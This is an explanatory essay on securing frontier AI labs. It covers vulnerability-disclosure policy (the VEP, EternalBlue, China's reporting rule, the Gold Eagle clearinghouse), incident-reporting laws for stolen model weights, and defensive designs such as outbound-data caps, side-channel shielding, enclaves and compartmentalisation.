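Reporting a flaw to the product's maker can protect many people without teaching them much about it, because the maker writes a patch that customers often install without knowing what was wrong. People who find flaws usually report them in private and set a deadline so that the maker can't ignore the report. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, gives makers 90 days. Its public list, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), shows the product and date of each report but not the flaw itself.

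A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) notes that AI now lets hackers turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by up to 70 per cent of websites, announced a patch for critical flaws. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions. Some attackers already knew about the flaws, but the announcement alerted many more.

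Withholding disclosure would not have helped the websites already under attack. The security company VulnCheck found in its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) that attackers exploited about 29 per cent of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day the flaws were made public. For the other 71 per cent, the first known attack came later, so firms that patched at once had a head start.

A report to a regulator is normally confidential, so attackers learn nothing from it unless it leaks, and other firms learn only what the regulator passes on. But if several labs each report one odd intrusion, the regulator may be the only one able to see that the same group was responsible.

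Other firms learn most about attack methods from public accounts of attacks. In autumn 2026 the security company Volexity caught intruders using three flaws in Ivanti devices, which give staff remote access to a company's network. Volexity told Ivanti, which fixed the flaws. Volexity also published indicators of compromise and detection rules. According to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026), Volexity found that the intruders could evade Ivanti's checking tool. A firm that only installed the patch might therefore still have had intruders in its network.

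Publishing such details also shows the intruders which traces to change. Volexity also lost the chance to learn what the intruders were after, because it stopped them quickly. A lab that finds a spy in its network has to choose between stopping the spy quickly and watching to learn more. It should usually stop the spy quickly, because it can't get stolen model weights back.

### How the US government decides whether to reveal a zero-day

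Intelligence agencies also find zero-days, and they can use them to spy instead of reporting them. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which to do. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The government created the process in 2010 but did not reveal it until 2014. The current rules are in the government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017).

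Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in software that AI labs use to manage their computing clusters. It submits the flaw to the VEP secretariat, which the NSA also runs, and recommends either telling the software's maker or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to seek a compromise.

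A board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Commerce and the Treasury, decides whether to disclose a flaw. It tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it tells the product's maker, within seven business days if possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. If an agency discovers that someone else is exploiting the flaw, the board's members must begin discussing it again by the next business day.

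The rules favour disclosure unless an agency can show an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. They list questions for the board to consider but give no formula for weighing the answers:

- **Defence:** How many people use the product, and how badly could an attacker hurt them? How likely are others to discover or acquire the flaw? Will enough users install a patch to make up for alerting attackers?
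- **Intelligence and policing:** How useful is the flaw, and could agencies get the same information another way? Would disclosure expose a source?
- **Business and foreign relations:** How would companies and other governments react if they learned that the United States had known?

A board using these questions could underrate a flaw in cluster software. Few firms use such software, so a board that mostly counted users would rate the flaw as minor, even if it gave access to the most valuable models in the country. The board would need a member who knows how labs work to see the danger.

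The board also has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can tell selected firms how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, restrict how American agencies use the flaw, or alert the maker indirectly. Labs are well suited to selective warnings because they are few and have much to lose.

Some flaws never reach the board because the rules allow exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners, which can include companies that sell flaws to the government. The rules also exclude badly configured devices, misuse of a product's normal features, and devices designed without any security. The VEP therefore does not cover a common way to attack a lab, in which a spy logs in with a stolen password and uses the software already on the machine.

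### What the annual count leaves out

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the director of national intelligence to publish each year how many flaws agencies disclosed through the VEP and how many of those the makers are known to have patched. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives only the number disclosed, which was 39 in fiscal year 2023. The office said it didn't know how many had been patched because nobody in the intelligence community collects that information.

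Of the 39 flaws, 29 were new submissions and ten came from earlier years. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the board must have voted at least once to keep those ten secret. The office didn't say why the decision changed. If it changed because foreign hackers had started using the same flaws, that would have been useful evidence about how safe it is to keep a flaw secret.

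The count also omits flaws kept secret. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true in 2023, they kept about four secret. But the percentage excludes flaws that did not go through review, and four flaws in widely used software could matter more than 39 in obscure products. Congress's intelligence committees receive fuller figures in a classified report.

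Only the reporting requirement is set by law, so a president can change the rest of the VEP. Jason Healey of Columbia University, a former CISA strategist, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. A lab shouldn't rely on the VEP to warn it about the flaws that the NSA finds most useful.

### The argument for keeping a flaw, and EternalBlue

The best reason to keep a flaw secret is that exploiting it may reveal a worse threat. According to the VEP's rules, this is sometimes the only way to discover a major intrusion. If the NSA used a flaw to read the files of a Chinese hacking unit, it might find out that the unit was already inside an AI lab. Disclosing the flaw could protect the lab from one method of attack but deprive it of a warning about the intrusion.

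Withholding a flaw works only while nobody else has it. A 2017 RAND study found that zero-days typically lasted about seven years, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile each year. At that rate, a particular flaw has about a one in four chance of being found by someone else within five years. The agency may accept that risk for a valuable source.

AI has probably made discovery more likely since then. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure, reports that an Anthropic programme had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects by July 2026. If AI raised the yearly rate of discovery to 30 per cent, the chance of discovery over five years would be 83 per cent. AI would also make it easier for the NSA to replace any flaw it gave up. Both changes strengthen the case for telling makers sooner.

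Another danger is that someone steals the secret from the agency. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years, and former employees called the intelligence it produced extraordinary. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

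In May 2017, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit, to spread WannaCry, which locked hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russia's military intelligence service used it in NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion. Legal scholars still cite both attacks when discussing the risks of governments keeping software flaws secret, as in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024).

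If the NSA had disclosed the flaw five years earlier, WannaCry's victims would have had time to replace many of their old machines. In the NSA's defense, some would still have ignored the patch, since many hadn't installed the one Microsoft released two months before the attack. The Shadow Brokers' leak was also worse than an ordinary disclosure because it gave attackers a finished tool, which they would otherwise have had to build themselves after working out the flaw from a patch.

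Using a secret tool can also expose it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used a version of a different NSA tool a year before the Shadow Brokers' leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool after observing an NSA attack.

The VEP's questions cover how likely an adversary is to "acquire" a flaw, including by stealing it. But the agency that wants to keep the flaw also knows the most about its own security, and has an obvious reason to be optimistic about it. EternalBlue may never have faced proper scrutiny anyway. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and did so internally.

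EternalBlue weakens the case for keeping a flaw in widely used software secret for years, because the NSA needed to hide it from every hostile state throughout that time and failed. It doesn't prove that agencies should disclose every flaw, since the public can't compare the damage with what the NSA learned by using the exploit.

### China's 48-hour rule

American companies don't have to tell their government about flaws in their products, but since September 2021 China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The Chinese rule also restricts what people may publish before a patch is ready, and forbids them to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

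Few makers can write and distribute a patch in two days, so the ministry regularly learns of flaws before they are fixed. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares the reports with other government bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This gives Chinese spies access to the reports, but it doesn't prove that they used any particular one in an attack. The ministry would also have reason to collect the reports if it wanted only to protect Chinese networks.

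China has enforced the priority the rule gives to telling the government promptly. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of products, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software, as is normal in most countries. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly.

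The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process deals with flaws that American agencies have found or bought, whereas China also collects flaws that companies find. So if an AI lab reports a flaw to a supplier that makes the lab's equipment in China, the Chinese state may learn of it within two days, while the lab is still waiting for the repair.

### How an early warning can leak

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives trusted security companies details of flaws before it releases a patch. They can then update their products so that customers are protected on the day the patch appears, when attackers start studying it. The program has included about a dozen Chinese companies.

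In July 2025, hackers attacked organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, on their own servers. A researcher had shown Microsoft the original flaws at a hacking contest in May. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, whose team ran the contest, said that Microsoft had told its partners about the flaws in stages on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, a day after the attacks began, but it didn't fully work, and Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes later that month. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of them state actors.

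Childs suspected a leak from the partner programme. The timing fits, and the attackers can't have learned of the flaws from a patch, because none existed yet. But they might have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from someone connected with the contest. Microsoft investigated without publicly identifying a culprit. It had reason to be suspicious because it had expelled a Chinese partner in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

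Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft had restricted what it shares with partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These partners no longer get sample code showing how to exploit a flaw. Instead, they get a written description when the patch is released to everyone. Their customers now get protection later, which increases the risk to the many Chinese organisations that use Microsoft's products and have nothing to do with spying.

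Before sharing an early warning, AI labs should also consider whether the recipient's government can demand the information. If it can, a confidentiality agreement offers little protection, and the lab may not learn of the demand.

### The clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

The US government now runs its own system for collecting software flaws before makers have fixed them. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register. The order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws, check the results, and help distribute patches.

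On 14 July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* described the same body as a coordination group between AI developers and providers of essential services. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quoted an official who said that engineers from industry and government would decide which flaws to fix first and then fix them. The White House declined to name the companies involved.

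The system is meant to reduce the workload of the people who fix software. AI can find flaws much faster than volunteers can repair them, and several people may report the same one. In August, CISA and the Treasury released a tool that screens the reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that pass go to an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, where specialists work with the software's makers on a fix.

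At the end of October, Jay Gazlay, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he also said that most flaws "can be safely ignored" because attackers can't reach them or do much with them. These announcements describe the system's capacity but include little about its results. In August, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had urged the government to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped.

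Moussouris thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if the government ran it well, but she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts. Other specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that private groups were already doing the work and that CISA, which Congress had tasked with raising awareness of flaws, should lead it instead of the Treasury. A former official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* said that firms also know little about how the government would protect them if they reported a flaw.

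A central store of unpatched flaws would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported at the launch that officials were still building a way to send flaws to the right people without leaks, the problem Microsoft had with its partners. In November the Treasury's financial crimes bureau disclosed that someone had gained access to some of its systems. International Business Times UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026) gives no sign that the intrusion involved Gold Eagle, but the intrusion shows that the department is a target.

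Firms may also wonder whether the NSA, which helped to form the clearinghouse, could exploit a flaw before the vendor fixes it. The VEP's rules exempt flaws that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly, so the board wouldn't normally consider keeping one secret. A clear public promise that no agency will exploit flaws submitted to Gold Eagle would reassure firms more, and would distinguish the American system from the Chinese one.

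Gold Eagle could help fix a vulnerability in a lab's cluster software, but it wouldn't reveal that a foreign service was trying to get someone hired at the lab to exploit it. The White House promised "threat" information as well as fixes, but the order covers only software flaws and patches. A firm that wants to report an attack in progress has to do so elsewhere, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in a September 2026 client alert.

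Some secret knowledge could still reach firms through Gold Eagle's ranking of flaws. If the NSA knows that a foreign service is preparing to exploit a flaw, officials can move it to the top of the list without saying why. Firms that follow the list would then be safer, and the attacker would see only one urgent patch among many.

### Whether a lab has to report stolen weights

Four sets of rules might require a firm to tell a government about a theft of model weights. They differ most on whether the firm must report any such theft or only one that causes further harm.

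| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Does theft of weights alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Larger firms in critical infrastructure sectors | 72 hours | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed it | 5 days for a serious security breach | Yes |
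| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud and data-centre providers, among others | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | Usually, if a covered provider loses them |

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, which requires CISA to set the details by rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. Under the proposal, firms would have to report any incident that caused a "substantial loss of confidentiality", which should include the theft of a lab's most valuable files. Labs would probably be covered as part of the information technology sector. Of the four, the act is the most useful to other firms, because it requires CISA to search reports of continuing threats for indicators and share those indicators without naming the victim.

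SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office. The law covers the theft of model weights only when it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a lab's best model and study it for years without the lab having to tell California. The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

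The EU's code of practice counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident even if nobody has used them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. The AI Act, the law behind the code, defines serious incidents by their harm to people, property, the environment, basic rights or critical infrastructure. A developer that hasn't signed could therefore argue that it needn't report a theft until the theft causes one of these harms.

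NIS2 covers cloud providers but doesn't list AI labs. Under its detailed rules, a cloud provider has to report an incident that could expose its own trade secrets, or one in which an attacker compromises the confidentiality of data connected with its service. As a cloud provider, Google would have to report the loss of its own model weights, and a provider that hosted another lab's weights would probably have to report their loss too. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet might also count as a cloud provider, and should check this with its lawyers before an attack happens.

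A lab can report only the thefts it notices, and some state actors stay hidden for years. Short deadlines also produce reports with little detail. Microsoft needed ten days to work out how Storm-0558 was getting in, so a 72-hour report would have given the wrong method. Regulators need to require later corrections as firmly as they require the first report.

The rules may change again. According to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026 may yet agree on national standards for reporting incidents. A federal standard would help labs more if it covered the theft of model weights even when no injury resulted.

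### A proposal to report within 24 hours

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed a stricter system in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" arguing, with evidence, that the model didn't pose an unacceptable threat. The case might claim, for example, that the model couldn't help a novice attack a power station.

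Any event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident. If the developer found the model coaching a novice through such an attack, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack failed. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

Ortega took the deadline from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must report an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity, and laboratories must report the escape of a genetically engineered organism within 24 hours. Both must also report near misses. The power to impose changes on every developer has a precedent too, since American regulators tightened fire safety rules for nuclear plants after a 1975 plant fire.

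Labs would learn more from this power to require fixes from all developers than from the reporting. If one developer's safeguards failed, the others would have to fix the same weakness, without needing to hear about it from a competitor. The developer that had the incident would also have no reason to fear being the only one to pay for repairs.

Ortega admits that developers could avoid reporting by making as few claims as possible. He suggests letting the agency review each document before the model's release so that every document includes some basic claims. He leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and developers would probably argue about that just when a report was needed.

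Ortega designed the system mainly for threats from models in public use. A theft of weights could be covered if the developer's claims relied on safeguards that the thief could remove. But theft of an unreleased model, which a foreign service may want even more, wouldn't be covered because the developer wouldn't yet have had to write a national security case. Extending the requirement to models in internal use, which Ortega says is possible in principle, would close much of that gap.

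### Learning after an attack

Reports written in the first few days rarely explain why an attack succeeded. The US government used to have a board that investigated such questions, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and private companies. It couldn't force anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated with its inquiry into Storm-0558's theft of government email.

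The board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also asked other large cloud providers how they managed their signing keys, and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked, such as automatic replacement of old keys. This comparison was probably more useful to other firms than the criticism of Microsoft, because they could copy the protections without knowing how the group had stolen the key.

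An outside inquiry can also lead a victim to correct its account of an attack. Microsoft's explanation that the key had probably leaked in a crash file was unsupported, but the company did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Labs that believed the explanation might have spent the six months before the correction checking their own crash files for leaked keys.

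In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of the board, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies. Its inquiries were slow, and the Microsoft report appeared almost eleven months after the intrusion began. A report that late can still influence how firms design their next system, although it can't stop an attack.

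Other labs may never hear of an attack if there is no inquiry or duty to report it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

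According to the newspaper, the executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, and no customer or partner information had been stolen. These were reasonable grounds for not alarming the public, but weaker grounds for not telling the FBI, which could have checked whether the hacker was acting alone. Discussions between researchers may also reveal training methods, which can be worth more than a customer list.

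Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote to the board after the breach, arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information. He said the dismissal was politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to his firing and disputed many of his claims about its work.

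SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because the hacker didn't take any weights or injure anyone. The EU's code might have required a report if OpenAI had judged the incident to be a serious security breach related to a model. Other labs also used internal messaging systems, but for more than a year they couldn't learn from the public record that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's.

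## Protecting AI systems against methods nobody has described

A lab may never hear how an intruder got into a competitor's network, and nobody outside a foreign intelligence service can describe a method that the service hasn't used yet. Some security specialists therefore start from what the lab wants to protect. A thief who wants to run a model elsewhere has to get a copy of its weights out of the building through some channel, such as a network cable, a disk in someone's bag or a radio signal. The lab can narrow those channels without knowing which technique the thief will use.

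RAND's 2024 study advises labs, from level 3 upwards, to assume that attackers have access or abilities nobody expected. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" when an attacker is persistent, and that the particular bug hardly matters. The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach, so shrinking it also removes flaws that nobody has found yet.

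### Limiting how fast data can leave

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An intruder could copy them in under two days over a link that carries 100 megabits per second. If the lab's hardware lets only 1 megabit per second leave, copying them would take about 185 days. These times are the same whether the intruder got in with a stolen password, a bribed engineer or a flaw that only one government knows about.

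*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes a cap on outgoing data as a backstop in case every other protection fails. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working out how labs could resist the most capable states. Anthropic already limits outgoing data in a similar way, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

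A cap is practical only if the weights are much larger than what the model legitimately sends out. Text is compact enough that, at about 17 bits per token, a cap of 1 megabit per second would allow almost 60,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team but perhaps not for a commercial service with millions of users. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, found that asking a model to shorten its answer and then compressing the result reduced the answer to about 3 per cent of its original size. A lab that did this could set a lower cap. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought caps extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

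The delay helps only if someone notices the theft or the model goes out of date before the theft is finished. Intruders using Brickstorm went unnoticed for more than a year on average, so some spies would have time to finish. But a spy who filled the whole link for 185 days would crowd out the lab's own traffic, and staff should notice that. A spy who used only a tenth of the link would need about five years, and by then the model would be worth far less.

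If thieves could shrink the weights to a tenth of their size before sending them, the theft would take less than three weeks instead of 185 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger but still counts strict upload limits among the most effective defences. If a lab keeps copies in 50 data centres, each with its own 1-megabit link, a thief could take a different fiftieth of the weights from each and finish in under four days. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) points out that a limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights.

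### What the cap doesn't stop

Some secrets are too small for any practical cap on outbound data to protect. Labs encrypt stored model weights, and the key that decrypts them may be only 256 bits long. The key would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond, and even at one bit per second it would take less than five minutes. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted backup disk could then decrypt the model.

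A few bits can sometimes transfer a little of a model's ability too. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem it was solving. In one set of school maths problems, the small model then solved 23 per cent of the ones it had got wrong but a stronger model had got right. It solved 19 per cent when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from working through the problems again. A spy would also have to ask ten new questions for every new problem, so this method is a poor substitute for stealing the model.

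A channel that the designer overlooked is a more serious problem. A lab can ban pocket-sized 2-terabyte disks because everyone knows about them, but it can't ban a signal that its engineers believe carries no data. A lab that relies on design has to know every way data can leave, even though it doesn't have to know how an attacker will get in, and some of the knowledge it needs may be secret.

### The dispute over stray signals

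Computers give off faint radio waves, sound and vibration, and their power consumption changes with the calculation they are doing. In a side-channel attack, a spy measures these signals to work out what the computer is processing. Governments have worried about this for decades, and their standards for preventing it are called TEMPEST.

The usual view is that leaks through stray signals are too slow to carry a model's weights, although they could reveal a key. To collect 2 terabytes of weights in a year, a spy would need to receive about 500,000 bits per second continuously. At just one bit per minute, a spy could collect a 256-bit key in a little over four hours. A lab therefore needs some protection against stray signals even if the usual view is right.

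Harris and Harris think secret techniques may be far better than most specialists realise. They consider it plausible that some hostile states can extract weights directly under certain conditions, but they redacted their explanation. The one piece of evidence they could share was a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. That is impressive, but an architecture contains far less information than the weights of a large model, which are trillions of bits.

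Outsiders can't determine how serious a threat undisclosed methods pose. If university researchers try to extract a model's weights and fail, a state might still succeed. People who have seen the secret work can't publish it. Side channels were among the subjects on which RAND's experts disagreed most. Harris and Harris argue that only American intelligence agencies, with help from private specialists, can estimate the real threat. The brothers have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to think of anyone else who could make the estimate.

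Builders have to choose defences without knowing the attack methods, because some defences are hard to add later. Common measures include metal shielding, glass fibre instead of copper cable, and a minimum distance between computers and air ducts. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded rooms and shielded racks for the computers that hold the weights, but they don't specify how strong the racks' shielding should be. Too little shielding would let signals escape, and too much would waste money on every rack. An intelligence agency could tell builders how much they need without describing the attack.

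### Ways to enclose a model

In the task force's design, the weights stay in small enclaves inside a larger isolated network, which has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the lab has tested and approved. Anything too big for the capped link has to leave on an encrypted disk. Researchers use the larger network from guarded rooms without windows or wireless devices, where at least two authorised people must always be present.

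This design assumes that the lab has thought of every route in and out, including those that maintenance staff use. Attackers have found such routes before. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection.

Labs also have to bring in outside data, which an attacker may have altered to sabotage the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all such data in a separate area and screening it, but they admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Isolation therefore protects better against theft than against sabotage. To improve the screening, labs have to study real attacks, so they need intelligence about them.

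Confidential computing keeps a model's weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that is using them. The chip receives the decryption key only after proving that it is genuine and running approved software. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. The designer can therefore ignore how an intruder might take over the rest of the machine, but still has to know how someone might attack the chip itself.

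RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next big step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. The panel for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance. Commercial chips still had gaps when the task force published its draft in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor to keep their memory private. Manufacturers also didn't claim to protect against physical attacks, which is a serious weakness if the attacker is a state that can get a spy hired at a data centre.

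A lab could enclose its weights more tightly by loading them into a sealed hardware module, which would give out answers but never the weights and could erase its keys if someone tried to open it. RAND suggested adapting the tamper-resistant devices that banks use to guard encryption keys. The *AI Security Priorities* panel ranked the development of such a module eighth in importance. Its makers would have to know how a well-equipped laboratory might open it without triggering its tamper detection.

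The US government probably knows a good deal about this, but has kept some of its anti-tamper technology to itself. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that agencies license or release this technology to chip makers. A lab could then buy a product based on secret knowledge without learning the secret, which avoids most of the trouble with clearances and sanitised reports.

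None of these designs is safe if a state tampers with the hardware before it arrives. Most servers contain a small chip that monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these chips, and China is probably already targeting it. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installation of every part.

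No lab can protect its AI systems against attack methods nobody has described, but it can avoid depending on a single supplier. The task force would put two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on every link between sites, so that a spy has to defeat both. RAND applies the same idea more widely, recommending four independent layers of security at level 4 and eight at level 5. Suppose each layer has a one in five chance of failing against an unknown method. The chance that every layer fails is one in 625 with four layers and about one in 390,000 with eight. But if every layer relies on the same make of chip, one flaw in that chip may defeat them all. Someone who knows how states attack hardware is much better placed to judge whether the layers are independent.

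### Ideas that people carry out of the building

These protections do little for a lab's training methods, because a person can pass those on without taking anything out of the building. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea can make training ten times more efficient and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. Ten minutes of speech is about 1,500 words, or some 70,000 bits of text. The weights in the earlier example are more than 200 million times larger.

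In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's five levels to such ideas. Their 44 attack vectors fall into nine categories. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and other risks outside computer security as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. For example, an amateur who can't break into a lab's network can still overhear its staff at a conference.

The study's main answer is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Like a cap on outgoing data, this helps whether the leak comes from a bribe, a hacked laptop or a careless remark, because each person has less to give away. Suppose everyone who knows a method has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is 63 per cent if 100 people know the method, and just under 10 per cent if ten do.

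Keeping ideas secret hinders research, because researchers improve one another's ideas by talking about them. At the top two levels, a lab might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, vet them to government standards and move them into shielded offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, and think some may be impossible without government help. They accept that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas. That would be less of a burden, but a state with enough chips could use the stolen ideas to train a comparable model.

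### How long the strongest protection would take

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers, data-centre operators and national security leaders among the participants. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though Thiergart and colleagues note that those named don't necessarily endorse all of it.

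The task force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. Six months is realistic only if the slow work is already finished, so the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting. The draft omits many details, including the actual limit on how fast data can leave.

Other estimates are similar. The expert who told Harris and Harris that level 4 would take at least a year and a half to two years added that it would need "massive investment". Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national effort to develop the tools for level 5, along with a programme of prototype buildings. All these figures are informed guesses, because nobody has built an AI data centre at level 5. A former officer of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, told Harris and Harris that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate how hard it would be.

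The task force's date may also be too late. The task force is mainly concerned with a lab whose models do most of its research, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Isolation would cost such a lab less, because it would earn more of its money from using the model internally than from selling access, and so would need fewer connections to the outside world.

Labs can't do all of this without the government. Private background checks don't draw on secret records, and the task force doubts they are enough against the strongest states. Government contractors can buy a higher grade of encryption device than the one in the draft, and some trusted chip factories work only for government customers. Under the draft, a lab's own security chief would certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much that certificate would be worth.

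### Moving labs inside state security

A government could bring the labs' most sensitive work into buildings that it protects itself, instead of sending secret knowledge to the labs. Officials who knew that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with a cooling pump could then refuse to install it, without having to sanitise a report or persuade a purchasing manager.

Nevo proposes secure data centres that the government would own and companies would help to run, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. The programme would begin with small sites that run models but don't train them. If a lab discovered after training that a model would be dangerous if stolen, it could move the model to one of these sites in an emergency. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doesn't expect companies to pay for them, because they suffer only part of the harm from a stolen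 model and would fall behind any competitor that spent less on security.

A national project would go much further and bring the most advanced research under government supervision. A commission that advises Congress on China has recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Harris and Harris think the Energy Department would probably have to oversee it, in partnership with the labs. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such fast-moving research from day to day. The operators they interviewed didn't believe that defences alone could protect the project, so the brothers also want it to include operations against Chinese AI programmes. They accept that this could provoke retaliation.

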